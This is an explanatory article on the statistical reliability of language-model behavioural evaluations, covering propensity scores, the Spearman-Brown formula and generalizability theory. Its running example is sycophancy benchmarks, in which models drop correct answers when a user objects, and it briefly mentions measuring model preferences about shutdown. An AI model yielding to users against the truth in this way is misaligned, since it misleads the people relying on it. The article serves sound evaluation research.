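# Reliability of language-model behavioural evaluations that average many prompts into one score

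## What a propensity score is and what reliability means

A behavioural evaluation tests what a language model tends to do, such as flatter its user, deceive someone or break a rule, rather than what it is able to do. Researchers usually give the model many prompts, mark each response as showing the behaviour or not, and report the share that show it as the propensity score. Other prompts would have given a somewhat different score, and reliability concerns how different. Psychometrics, the science of psychological testing, has studied the same question in tests of people since the early twentieth century, and most of the tools come from that field.

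One such evaluation measures how often a model drops a correct answer when the user objects. Doing so is a form of sycophancy, the tendency to side with the user at the expense of the truth. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) ran an early version of this test in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They asked the model a question, replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", let the model respond and then asked for a final answer. Claude 1.3, an Anthropic model of the time, wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of the questions.

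Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLMs Give In*, ran a much larger version with medical questions, which shows how an evaluation produces a single score. A context is the situation in which a prompt puts the model. Here it consists of a medical question, which sets the task, and a user who, for example, claims to be a physician and contradicts the model's correct answer without citing any evidence. The evaluator can word that context in many ways, such as "As a board-certified physician, I can tell you that..." One context in one wording is a prompt variant. Language models normally pick their words partly at random, so the same prompt variant can produce different responses, and each response is a sample. Ping and colleagues drew ten per condition. A judge, in this case another language model, then decided whether each response had shifted towards the user's false claim. On a subset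 of 480 trials, the judge's verdicts matched human labels with a Cohen's kappa of 0.866 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). Averaged over 500 questions and five models, the models gave up a correct answer in 6.99% of the trials in which the user objected after the model had answered, from 0.41% for GPT-OSS-120B to 14.12% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-70B.

The score on those 500 questions should stand for a universe of prompts, meaning all the prompts that the evaluator could equally well have used. The evaluator has to choose what belongs in that universe. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, object that a single summary score is sensitive to the mix of situations in the benchmark. The medical data support this objection, since questions on epidemiology and risk factors had a pooled rate of 16.6%, against 1.8% to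 5.5% for the other categories. An evaluator who picked more questions on epidemiology and risk factors would report more sycophancy from the same models.

### Propensity and capability

*Thinking About Propensity Evaluations*, a work-in-progress post from early 2024, quotes a short version of the distinction from the evaluation group Apollo Research: capability is whether a model "can" do something, and propensity is whether it "wants" to. "Wants" is not meant literally, since the post limits propensity to what a model does and leaves motives out. In practice, evaluators mostly count how often the behaviour occurs. There is a close parallel in human testing. *Large language model psychometrics*, a review by Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025), explains that cognitive tests measure speed and accuracy, while personality tests measure typical behaviour.

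Capability and propensity require different evidence. One success at a hard task, unless it was luck, is strong evidence that a model has the capability, but one dropped answer shows only that the model's rate of dropping answers is above zero. More capability also means better performance, whereas Romero-Alvarado and colleagues stress that both too much and too little of a propensity can do harm. A model that never changes its answer scores perfectly on the sycophancy test but cannot correct its own mistakes. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) therefore counted changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right. After the same uninformative objection, and with room for a full reply, the small open model Qwen3-4B abandoned 13.6% of its right answers on one question set and corrected 43.2% of its wrong ones.

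A propensity score can partly measure capability, because a model that never had the right answer cannot abandon it when a user pushes back. Evaluators therefore usually count only questions that the model got right at first. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) also requires the model to answer correctly after the answer options swap places, which filters out lucky guesses. These filters do not remove differences in confidence. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* that an answer changes only when the user's pressure outweighs the model's confidence in it. A lower rate of changed answers may therefore mean that a model gives less weight to the user, or that it was more confident in its answers to begin with.

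### Reliability, validity and the standard error

Suppose an evaluator scores twenty models. The scores will differ, partly because the models differ and partly through the luck of which prompts and samples went into the evaluation. Reliability is the first part as a share of the whole:

reliability = variance of the models' true rates ÷ (variance of the true rates + error variance)

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and a model's true rate is the average it would show over the universe of prompts. Reliability is 1 when every difference between scores reflects a difference between models, and 0 when none of them do.

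Reliability is therefore a property of an evaluation and a set of models together. If the models all behave alike, reliability is zero, however carefully anyone measures them. For example, Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, used five prompt formats to test eight models' preferences about 15 outcomes, such as shutdown or the loss of memory. Five models gave enough usable answers for the main analysis, which found no variance between models on four of the outcomes. A small set of models also makes reliability hard to estimate precisely. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports a reliability coefficient of 0.251 for a composite of safety benchmarks, but with only five models the 95% interval ran from 0.000 to 0.879, so the composite could be anything from useless to very good.

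The standard error of one model's score describes how far that score is likely to lie from the model's own true rate, in percentage points. Reliability also depends on how much the true rates differ between models, so the standard error alone does not establish it, though people often report it as if it did. If the standard error is 3 points and the models' true rates have a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 10 points, reliability is 100 ÷ (100 + 9), or about 0.92. If the true rates have a standard deviation of only 2 points, the same standard error gives 4 ÷ (4 + 9), or about 0.31, and the ranking is mostly luck. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, calculates the standard error from reliability by multiplying the standard deviation of the observed scores by the square root of one minus the reliability. With a standard deviation of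 5 points and a reliability of 0.90, the standard error is about 1.6 points, so two models less than about 3 points apart may swap places if the evaluation is repeated.

Validity is whether a score measures what it is meant to measure. The chapter gives the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, which is reliable but wrong. In Lee's experiments, the open model OLMo-2 7B never changed an answer when it had to name its final answer at once, with no reasoning. When it could give full replies, it abandoned 19.7% of its right answers. An evaluator could repeat the first test any number of times, get 0% each time, and learn very little about how the model behaves in an ordinary conversation.

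Definitions cause the same kind of problem. *FIGS* (2026) criticises SycEval, a well-known sycophancy benchmark, for counting every change in correctness as sycophancy, even when a model rightly corrects itself after a valid challenge. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, found five core ways of operationalising sycophancy in the literature, and criticise this research for not examining whether people perceive the resulting behaviour as sycophantic. Adding prompts solves none of these problems. Reliability is still worth establishing first, because a score that changes with every sample of prompts cannot be a valid measure.

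### Three layers of variation

The luck in a score has layers, and they respond to different remedies.

Sampling noise is the variation in a model's responses when the evaluator reruns the same prompt. To account for it, Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) drew 20 samples per question and prompt version in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*. Turning off the randomness and taking only the model's most likely response does not show how often the model behaves a certain way. If a model caves in 20% of draws, its most likely response is to hold firm, so the evaluator records 0%.

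A quirk caused by a particular wording recurs whenever that wording is used, but it doesn't predict how the model will respond to other wordings of the same context. Sharma and colleagues object with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Yao and colleagues use the same two sentences in reverse order, and SycEval uses "I think you are wrong are you sure?". A human reader would see these as the same situation, but a model may well cave to them at different rates, and drawing a thousand samples from one wording would only measure the rate for that wording more precisely. Gupta and colleagues moved an instruction about the format of the reply from the objection to the original question, where it should make no difference. Caving rose by 19.0 points in one small model and fell by 7.8 points in another. The exact sizes deserve little weight, because the test covered only 36 shared questions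 and the two versions of the instruction also differed slightly in phrasing, but the difference between the two models was statistically significant (p = 0.0059).

A context effect depends on the situation rather than the phrasing, so it recurs when the prompt is reworded. In the medical study, models gave up a correct answer in 9.01% of trials when the objector claimed to be a physician and in 5.05% when the objector was a layperson. The effect had the same direction when the false claim came in the opening question instead. That prompt was quite different, so the result is some evidence that the effect does not depend on one particular wording.

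Random prompt noise is variation from sampling and quirks of wording, which doesn't help predict how the model will answer a new wording. A systematic context effect is a shift tied to an identifiable feature of the context. Averaging over enough wordings and samples removes random prompt noise, but systematic context effects stay hidden in the average.

### The components of an invented example

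Generalizability theory extends reliability theory to several sources of error at once. It splits the variance in responses into a component for each layer. The table below uses invented numbers for an evaluation like the one above, in which models drop a correct answer in 34% of responses on average and each context has its own set of wordings. Each entry is a variance component, the part of the variance of a single yes/no response that is due to one source. The last column gives its square root in percentage points, which is easier to picture.

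| Source | Variance component | Typical size (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.010 | 10 |
| Model-by-context | 0.020 | 14 |
| Model-by-wording | 0.010 | 10 |
| Sampling | 0.160 | 40 |
| Context main effect | 0.020 | 14 |
| Wording main effect | 0.005 | 7 |
| Total | 0.225 | |

The mean determines the total variance. If 1 stands for a dropped answer and 0 for a kept one, a response with mean p has variance p(1 − p). Here that is 0.34 × 0.66 = 0.2244, which matches the rounded components.

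The model component is the signal. Models' true rates vary around 34% with a standard deviation of 10 points, so a fairly sycophantic model might have a rate of 44% and a less sycophantic one 30%. The context main effect is the shift that a context produces in all models alike. For example, a physician who objects might raise every model's rate. The wording main effect is the shift that a particular phrasing within a context produces in all models alike.

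Model-by-context is the effect a context has on one model beyond its effect on the others. In the medical data, when the user objected without evidence, Mistral-Small-24B gave in 14.76% of the time and Qwen2.5-72B 7.91%. When the user cited one fabricated source, Mistral gave in 4.56% of the time and Qwen 12.55%. Averaged over all conditions with a later objection, the two models gave in at similar rates, 8.64% and 9.45%. Model-by-wording is the corresponding effect for phrasings, as with the format instruction that pushed two models in opposite directions.

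Sampling is the randomness that remains when model, context and wording are fixed. It is by far the largest entry because a single yes or no gives only a rough estimate of a probability. An evaluator needs at least two samples from the same prompt variant to separate it from the model-by-wording term.

When all models get the same prompts, the main effects of context and wording cancel out of comparisons between models. Suppose a prompt variant's context adds 14 points to every model's chance of dropping the answer, and its wording adds 2. Suppose also that on this prompt the model at 44% is 3 points less likely to drop the answer than its general rate and these effects would predict, and the model at 30% is 3 points more likely. Their chances are then 44 + 16 − 3 = 57% and 30 + 16 + 3 = 49%. The 16 points are in both figures, so they don't affect the difference. The two 3-point deviations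 do affect it, making the gap 8 points instead of the true 14.

For a comparison of models on shared prompts, the relevant variance is therefore 0.200 rather than 0.225, and the reliability of a single response is 0.010 ÷ 0.200, or 0.05. That is poor but not implausible. Stanford AIMS Lab reports about 0.09 for a single graded response in a worked example that keeps the main effect of the test questions in the denominator. Averaging many responses makes such scores usable.

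The main effects matter again when someone reads the score as a level ("this model gives in a third of the time") instead of a comparison, since a harsher set of contexts would have raised the figure for every model. They also matter when the prompts differ between models, which can easily happen. For example, an evaluation that scores each model only on the questions it first answered correctly gives each model its own question set. This happened to Gupta and colleagues, and the 19-point rise above was 14.3 points on all 42 questions that the model had answered correctly and 19.0 points on the 36 that both models had answered correctly. In the invented example, giving every model its own contexts would double the error variance from contexts, from 0.020 to 0.040.

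## The Spearman-Brown formula and what averaging over prompts gains

In the invented example, a single response has a reliability of 0.05, so comparing two models on one response each is nearly worthless. The average of 100 responses, each to a prompt in a new context, has a reliability of 0.84. The Spearman-Brown formula calculates the second figure from the first, and an evaluator can also solve it for the number of prompts needed to reach a given reliability.

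### Deriving the formula

Suppose an evaluator gives every model the same k prompts, each in a new context, and draws one sample per prompt. The main effects cancel because the models share prompts, so the error in a comparison comes only from the model-by-context, model-by-wording and sampling components. The variance of this error for a single response is 0.020 + 0.010 + 0.160 = 0.190.

The true rate is the same in all k responses, so it passes into the average unchanged, and its variance across models stays at 0.010. The errors differ from prompt to prompt and partly cancel. If they are independent, the variance of their sum is k times the variance of one error. Dividing the sum by k to get an average divides that variance by k², which leaves the error variance of a single response divided by k. With S for the variance of the true rates, E for the error variance of a single response and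 R for the reliability of the average, this gives:

R = S ÷ (S + E/k)

The reliability of a single response is r = S ÷ (S + E), which rearranges to E = S(1 − r)/r. After substituting this for E, S drops out, and multiplying top and bottom by kr gives the Spearman-Brown formula:

R = kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r)

With r = 0.05 and 100 prompts, R is 5 ÷ 5.95, or 0.84. Solving for k gives the number of prompts for a target reliability:

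k = R(1 − r) ÷ (r(1 − R))

Reaching a reliability of 0.90 takes 0.90 × 0.95 ÷ (0.05 × 0.10), or 171 prompts. The calculation can also be done mentally, because the ratio of signal variance to error variance grows in proportion to k. The ratio is 1 to 19 for one response, so for 171 responses it is 171 to 19, or 9 to 1, which is a reliability of 0.90.

Spearman (1910), in *Correlation Calculated from Faulty Data*, and Brown (1910), in *Some Experimental Results in the Correlation of Mental Abilities*, published the formula in adjacent articles of the same journal issue. They apparently found it independently, according to Traub (1997), in *Classical Test Theory in Historical Perspective*. Spearman had shown in 1904 that measurement error makes the correlation between two abilities look weaker than it is. Correcting for this requires the reliability of each test, which the new formula let psychologists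 calculate from the two halves of a single test.

### Diminishing returns

The table applies the formula to the invented example. The standard error, √(0.190 ÷ k), applies to comparisons on shared prompts.

| Prompts | Reliability | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 43.6 |
| 10 | 0.34 | 13.8 |
| 50 | 0.72 | 6.2 |
| 100 | 0.84 | 4.4 |
| 171 | 0.90 | 3.3 |
| 361 | 0.95 | 2.3 |
| 1,881 | 0.99 | 1.0 |

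The first 50 prompts raise reliability from 0 to 0.72, the next 50 add 0.12, and the next 100 add only 0.07. Going from 0.95 to 0.99 takes about 1,500 more prompts. The standard error falls with the square root of the number of prompts, so halving it always takes four times as many prompts.

Whether a reliability of 0.84 is good enough depends on how far apart the models' true rates are. With 100 prompts, the difference between two scores has a standard error of about 6.2 points, because both scores contain error. If the errors are roughly normal, an evaluation will rank two models with true rates of 44% and 30% in the wrong order about one time in a hundred, and two models 5 points apart about one time in five.

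### Estimating reliability from scores

In a real evaluation, nobody knows the variance components in advance, so evaluators estimate reliability from the scores. In the split-half method, the evaluator randomly divides the prompts into two halves, scores every model on each half and correlates the two sets of scores across models. The correlation estimates the reliability of an evaluation with half as many prompts, and the formula with k = 2 converts it to an estimate for the full set. In the example, two halves of 50 prompts should correlate at about 0.72, and 2 × 0.72 ÷ 1.72 gives 0.84 again.

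Different splits give different answers, though, and there are about 5 × 10²⁸ ways to split 100 prompts in half. Kuder and Richardson addressed this problem in *The Theory of the Estimation of Test Reliability* (1937) with a formula that gives a single estimate for tests with yes/no items. Cronbach's alpha extends it to other kinds of items:

alpha = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the variances of single prompts ÷ variance of the total score)

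If responses to different prompts are unrelated, the variance of the total score equals the sum of the variances of the individual prompts, and alpha is 0. If the same models tend to give in on prompt after prompt, their totals spread out and alpha rises. *Proof of Reliability Convergence to 1 at Rate of Spearman–Brown Formula* (Ellis and Sijtsma, 2024) shows that alpha is the Spearman-Brown formula with r replaced by the average covariance between two prompts (how far they vary together across models) divided by the average variance of one prompt. In the example this is 0.010 ÷ 0.200, the same 0.05 as before.

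The intraclass correlation is a third estimate, which researchers often use for human raters. It has one version for a single rating and another for the average of k ratings. Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, checked the formula against it on 353 pairs of words that people had rated for similarity. In the original data, the intraclass correlation was 0.590 for a single rating and 0.950 for the average of 13. Putting 0.590 into the Spearman-Brown formula gives 0.949. Wong and Paritosh also collected two new sets of 13 ratings per pair to compare their averages directly. The formula tracked the results closely, even when they gave it only two ratings per pair. They cite proofs from 2017 that the formula and the k-rater intraclass correlation agree in expectation, except under a model in which the raters are the only ones of interest and each may treat the items differently.

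In a behavioural evaluation, prompts take the place of the raters and language models that of the word pairs. The same formula applies, so when r is low, high reliability requires averaging over many prompts. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026), three annotators rated about 300 questionnaire items on several dimensions. Averaging their ratings raised reliability from 0.700 to 0.875 on "inner-life content", but only from 0.158 to 0.361 on "human-world dependence". By the formula, it would take 38 annotators to reach 0.875 on the second dimension.

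All of this requires scores from several models. Ye and colleagues note that many studies of language models instead compute alpha within one model, treating it as if it were a population of people. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), for example, reports an alpha for each model, with the model's 30 runs as the observations. An alpha computed this way can be misleading, because a model that answers almost identically in every run can have an alpha near zero when there is hardly any variation between runs for the items to share. In *Behavioral Coherence* (2025), models answered a scale about stigma in the role of people from different demographic groups, and Gemma-4B's answers on one subscale varied so little that alpha was undefined.

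Repeating the same measurement can err in the opposite direction, by making reliability look too high. In a pilot for *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026), a judge scored 20 responses twice and gave the same scores both times. The reliability coefficient was therefore 1.000, as it would be for a terrible judge that repeated its scores. To find out how much adding prompts would improve reliability, an evaluator has to estimate r from different prompts given to several models.

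### When the formula holds

Textbooks usually derive the formula for parallel items, which all measure the same thing equally well. Behavioural prompts are not parallel, because some distinguish between models much better than others. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) faces the same difficulty with judges. It applies the formula to five judge models from different providers, acknowledges that they are only approximately interchangeable, and treats the result as an upper bound on the reliability of their average. Even that bound is uncertain, because the r in the calculation comes only from the four pairs of judges that include one particular Claude model, and the other six pairs may agree more or less.

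Generalizability theory replaces the requirement of parallel items with random sampling. If the evaluator draws prompts at random from the universe of prompts, they can differ in quality, because each draw is equally likely to produce a good one. Ellis and Sijtsma point out that the Spearman-Brown formula is exact for this kind of reliability if and only if the error variance of k items is the error variance of one item divided by k. Random draws with independent errors meet that condition on average.

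Hardly anyone draws prompts at random, but Ellis and Sijtsma argue that random sampling is still a reasonable model when many other items would have served equally well. That condition is plausible when an evaluator generates several hundred contexts from a written specification and keeps them all, but much less so when the evaluator tries out prompts on a few models and keeps those that produce the most striking behaviour. In the second case, the formula would describe how reliability grows with more prompts of the striking kind, and we can infer little from that about the universe of prompts the score is meant to represent.

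Researchers already disagreed in 1910 about whether measurement errors are independent. Brown objected to Spearman's correction of correlations, arguing that measurement errors are not really random. As Traub recounts, Spearman replied that the correction applied only to "accidental" errors and not to "regular" ones. If errors were linked, for instance because someone was ill during both tests, he thought the investigator should design a better experiment. The Spearman-Brown formula likewise assumes that errors are not linked. A hundred paraphrases of one context share that context's effect on each model, so their errors are correlated and averaging over them improves reliability less than the formula predicts.

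### Prompts that measure several things

A sycophancy evaluation might include medical facts, political opinions and feedback on poems, and a model that is sycophantic on one may not be on another. Ellis and Sijtsma proved that the Spearman-Brown formula applies even to such a mixture if the test is long enough, though psychometricians had commonly believed it did not. If items are random draws, errors are uncorrelated and the variances are finite (as they must be for yes/no responses), reliability converges to 1 as the test grows, at the rate the formula gives, no matter how many things the items measure.

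The proof uses the law of large numbers. As items accumulate, a test-taker's average true score on the test approaches their average over the whole pool. The average error variance per item approaches a fixed value, so the error variance of the test score shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of items, and reliability converges to 1. If all test-takers have the same average over the pool, however, the true differences between their scores vanish in the long run and reliability converges to 0. High reliability therefore shows that models differ consistently on the pool as a whole, but not that the pool measures a single behaviour.

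The formula can overpredict reliability when tests are short. Ellis and Sijtsma simulated item pools and compared random tests of 10 to 50 items. When the items measured one trait, the formula overpredicted the average reliability of the longer tests by at most 0.02. When they measured five unrelated traits, it overpredicted by up to 0.12. Predictions from individual tests can also be far off. Predicting the reliability of 50 items from 20 gave a mean absolute error of only 0.02 over 18,000 simulated cases, but the worst prediction was off by 0.43.

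The overprediction arises because Ellis and Sijtsma count a test-taker's stable peculiarities on the chosen items as part of the true score. The same happens in the invented example if the evaluator estimates reliability by running the same prompts twice. With ten prompts, the signal variance then includes the model-by-context and model-by-wording effects and is 0.010 + 0.030/10 = 0.013. The sampling variance is 0.016, so the reliability is 0.45. The formula then predicts 0.89 for 100 prompts, but two runs of the same 100 prompts would correlate at 0.87, because the peculiarities average out as prompts are added. Across two different sets of 100 prompts, the correlation would be 0.84.

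An evaluator with a small and varied pilot should therefore take the number of prompts that the formula recommends as a minimum.

### The same prompts with more similar models

So far the models' true rates have had a standard deviation of 10 points. Suppose the evaluator now compares models that are more alike, with a standard deviation of 5 points, so that the model variance is 0.0025 instead of 0.010. If the other components stay the same, the standard error with 100 prompts is still 4.4 points, but reliability falls from 0.84 to 0.0025 ÷ (0.0025 + 0.0019), or 0.57. Reaching 0.90 would take 684 prompts instead of 171, because halving the models' standard deviation quadruples the number needed.

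Psychologists have long known about this effect. *Procedures in employment psychology*, an early textbook, gives the example of a test with a reliability of 0.50 in one group. The reliability should rise to 0.87 in a group whose scores have twice the standard deviation, whereas doubling the length of the test would raise it only to 0.67. For this reason, Kuder and Richardson noted in a footnote that an investigator must also report the variance of the group tested.

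The narrow case is often the relevant one for language models, because people mostly want to choose between current models of similar quality. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) compared ten current frontier models on benchmarks of response quality scored by judge models. Differences between the models accounted for 1.9% of the variance on the paper's own items, 2.8% on MT-Bench and 15.7% on Arena-Hard. If we take these shares as r, reaching a reliability of 0.90 would require roughly 460, 310 and 50 items. These figures are rough, and probably too high if the shares count differences in item difficulty as error, because those differences cancel when all models answer the same items. They still show that the number of items needed can depend heavily on the benchmark when models are close in quality.

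Models' safety scores can be even closer together. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, the estimated variance of the models' true scores was about 0.00069, a standard deviation of 2.6 points. The variance from the interaction between model and benchmark was much larger, at about 59% of the total random variance. The reliability coefficient of 0.251 also depended heavily on which data were included. It rose to 0.58 without the sycophancy benchmark and fell to 0.00 when the analysis included data that the main analysis had excluded.

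An evaluator can raise reliability, deliberately or not, by adding a few old or unusually badly behaved models to the comparison, without improving any of the prompts. The higher reliability is correct for the wider set of models, but it is weak evidence that the evaluation can separate the best ones.

### Which figure to report

A claim about one model's level, such as "this model gives in less than 40% of the time", requires a standard error but no reliability coefficient. In the example, including the main effects of context and wording raises the error variance of a single response from 0.190 to 0.215, and the standard error with 100 prompts from 4.4 to 4.6 points. A claim that one named model is more sycophantic than another doesn't require a reliability coefficient either, but it does require the standard error of the difference, which is 6.2 points here.

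A ranking requires the reliability of the average over all k prompts, for the set of models in the ranking. Research on capability benchmarks supports looking at error relative to spread. *Signal and Noise* (2025) tested whether decisions that developers make with small models carry over to large ones. The ratio between the spread of scores and the noise was a good guide to whether they did, but neither was a good guide on its own.

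Reports should state the standard deviation of the models' true rates next to the reliability, so that readers can recalculate the reliability for a set of models whose rates vary less. The standard deviation of the observed scores is larger because those scores contain error. In the example it would be about 10.9 points, and subtracting the squared standard error from the observed variance, then taking the square root, gives the true rates' standard deviation of 10 points.

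The reliability of a single response, r, is useful for planning a longer evaluation and for comparing evaluations of different lengths. *Spearman-Brown formula* (Evans, 2021) describes a questionnaire for young people with seven negatively worded items and three positively worded ones. If the three positive items had a reliability of 0.35, seven items of the same quality would have a reliability of about 0.56 just because there are more of them. Comparing the reliabilities of the two sets directly would therefore make the negative items look better even if they were not.

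Wong and Paritosh recommend reporting the reliability of both a single rating and the average, partly because some readers distrust reliability that comes from adding more ratings instead of improving the instructions to raters. The same recommendation applies to prompts. A propensity score with R = 0.84 is equally dependable for ranking whether it comes from 100 prompts with r = 0.05 or from 21 prompts with r = 0.20. However, an evaluator using the better prompts could raise R to 0.90 by adding only 15 more.

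## Why a hundred paraphrases are not a hundred independent prompts

Each of the 100 prompts in the previous section put the models in a different context. It is much quicker to write one context and have a language model rephrase it. Suppose an evaluator takes a single context, a physician who contradicts a correct medical answer without citing evidence, and words it in 100 ways. Every model responds once to each wording.

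To estimate r, the reliability of a single response, the evaluator correlates responses to one wording with responses to another across models. Responses to two wordings of one context share each model's true rate, with a variance of 0.010, and the context's particular effect on each model, with a variance of 0.020. Their covariance is therefore 0.030, and dividing it by the variance of a single response, 0.200, gives a correlation of 0.15. Responses to prompts from different contexts would share only the true rate and correlate at 0.05. With r = 0.15 and 100 prompts, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the average score a reliability of 15 ÷ 15.85, or 0.95. Cronbach's alpha and the split-half method would give about the same figure because they rely on the same correlations.

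This figure is correct for a narrow question. If the evaluator wrote 100 new paraphrases about the same physician, the new scores would correlate with the old ones at 0.95. But the score should stand for a universe that also includes laypeople, political opinions and feedback on poems. For that purpose, the physician's particular effect on each model is error. It is the same in all 100 responses, so averaging leaves it at full size:

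0.010 ÷ (0.010 + 0.020 + 0.010/100 + 0.160/100) = 0.32

Adding paraphrases shrinks only the last two terms, which already total 0.0017. Even with infinitely many paraphrases, reliability would not exceed 0.010 ÷ 0.030, or 0.33. If the evaluator instead spreads the 100 responses over ten contexts with ten wordings each, the context effects partly cancel and reliability is 0.73.

The size of the problem depends on the model-by-context component, which is 9% of the total variance in the invented example. In *EVA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for voice agents, the interaction between model and scenario accounted for 4% to 18% of the variance in scores across 22 combinations of domain and metric, with a median of 11%. Those scores measure how well an agent performs, so they are only indirect evidence about propensities.

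*Safety Under Scaffolding* compared asking a model directly with a set-up that splits each task into parts, gives them to separate calls of the model and combines the results. On the same sycophancy questions, splitting the tasks made Claude Opus 4.6 more sycophantic by 16.8 points and Llama 4 less sycophantic by 18.8 points. Part of this effect probably comes from the change in format, because most of the separate calls no longer contained the answer options. Still, how these models compare would depend heavily on which of the two set-ups an evaluator used, however many questions the test contained.

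### The general formula

The Spearman-Brown formula puts all error in a single term that shrinks as prompts are added, whereas generalizability theory gives each source of error its own term. Gleser, Cronbach and Rajaratnam (1965) extended the theory from one source of error to several in *Generalizability of Scores Influenced by Multiple Sources of Variance*. Cronbach, Gleser, Nanda and Rajaratnam gave the first comprehensive account in *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements* (1972), and Brennan's textbook *Generalizability Theory* (2001) is more accessible.

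In this theory, the object of measurement is whatever the scores describe, and a facet is any aspect of the procedure that could have been different. Here the models are the object of measurement, and context and wording are facets. *Ask Which, Not How Good* points out that some earlier applications of the theory to language models made the test item the object of measurement. Those applications show how consistently annotators or judges score the items, but not whether a benchmark can distinguish between models.

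An analysis has two stages. In a generalizability study, the evaluator estimates the variance components. In a decision study, the evaluator uses them to predict the reliability of any planned design. Brennan (1992), in the teaching module *Generalizability Theory*, gives a simple rule for the second stage: divide each component by the number of separate conditions that the score averages over. For C contexts, W wordings per context and R samples per wording, this gives:

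reliability = s_m ÷ (s_m + s_mc/C + s_mw/(CW) + s_e/(CWR))

Here s_m is the variance component for models, s_mc for model-by-context, s_mw for model-by-wording and s_e for sampling. There are C contexts, CW different wordings and CWR samples in all. More contexts therefore shrink all three error terms, more wordings per context shrink the wording and sampling terms, and more samples per wording shrink only the sampling term. In the example, a hundred samples of a single prompt give a reliability of 0.24, and more samples cannot raise it above 0.25.

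The third term is correct only if each context has its own wordings. Many evaluators write a few templates, such as ten ways of saying "are you sure?", and reuse them in every context. If a template affects a model in the same way everywhere, ten contexts with ten shared templates contain only ten wording effects, not a hundred. The third term is then 0.010/10 instead of 0.010/100, and reliability falls from 0.73 to 0.68. Gleser and colleagues derived the same contrast for patients whom several raters observe. The effects of the occasions average out faster when each rater chooses separate occasions than when all raters observe on the same ones.

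The Spearman-Brown formula is a special case of this one. It is exact when the evaluator adds contexts and keeps W and R the same, because every error term then shrinks in proportion. Going from ten contexts to twenty raises reliability from 0.73 to 0.84, as Spearman-Brown predicts. Doubling the wordings per context instead adds the same number of prompts but raises reliability only to 0.78.

Brennan makes the same point with student essays graded by several raters. With three essay topics and two raters, the reliability is 0.74. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts 0.85 for twice as many topics, but the correct figure is 0.82, because adding topics does not reduce the two raters' disagreement about particular students. When prompts come in groups, an evaluator can therefore still use the formula by counting contexts instead of prompts.

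### The effective number of prompts

Survey researchers have a similar problem when they interview several people from the same village, whose answers tend to resemble each other. In 1965 the statistician Leslie Kish proposed the design effect, which is the actual variance of an average divided by the variance it would have if all the observations were independent. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective number of prompts:

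effective number = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the total number of prompts, m is the number per context, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between the errors of two prompts from the same context. In the example, ρ is the model-by-context component divided by the total error in a single response, 0.020 ÷ 0.190 = 0.105. This is lower than the 0.15 above because the 0.15 also included the models' true rates, which are not error.

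For 100 paraphrases of one context, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.105, or 11.4, so they count as about 9 independent prompts. For ten contexts with ten wordings each, the design effect is 1.95, so the 100 prompts count as about 51. Putting these effective numbers into the Spearman-Brown formula with r = 0.05 gives the correct reliabilities, 0.32 for the single context and 0.73 for the ten contexts.

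Every design in the table uses 100 responses per model. Repeated samples of one wording also share that wording's effect, so their ρ is 0.030 ÷ 0.190.

| Contexts | Wordings per context | Samples per wording | Effective number | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100 | 6 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 9 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 41 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 51 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 100 | 0.84 |

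As the number of wordings per context (m) grows, the effective number of independent prompts per context approaches 1/ρ, which is 9.5 here. Ten contexts can therefore never count as more than 95 independent prompts, however many paraphrases each has. If contexts have different numbers of wordings, the average is a reasonable approximation for m, according to *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026).

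Real evaluations can lose much more precision than the invented one. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) tests whether models can recommend maintenance for industrial equipment, using an average of about 45 questions generated from each rule. Results on questions from the same rule correlated at about 0.90, so several thousand questions gave about as much information as 130 independent ones. For a model that answered 75% of questions correctly, accounting for this correlation widened the 95% confidence interval from ±1.2 to ±7.5 points.

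Repeating a prompt can add even less. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had models judge the same item ten times. On one dataset, the ten judgments were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones, depending on the model. For the model whose judgments correlated least, unlimited repetition would have raised the figure only from 1.81 to 1.99. In *GYROval* (2026), models responded to 225 short scenarios about cultural values, 30 times each. The repeats were nearly identical because the runs used temperature 0, a setting that makes a model pick its most likely words. Treating all 6,750 runs as independent would have made the standard errors too small by a factor of about 5.5, roughly the square root of 30.

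The correlations in these cases are so high because a model's response to a given question hardly varies. In the invented example, the sampling component is large, so responses from one context often differ by chance and ρ is low. Evaluators should therefore not reuse a value of ρ from another benchmark, especially one that tests capability or uses temperature 0.

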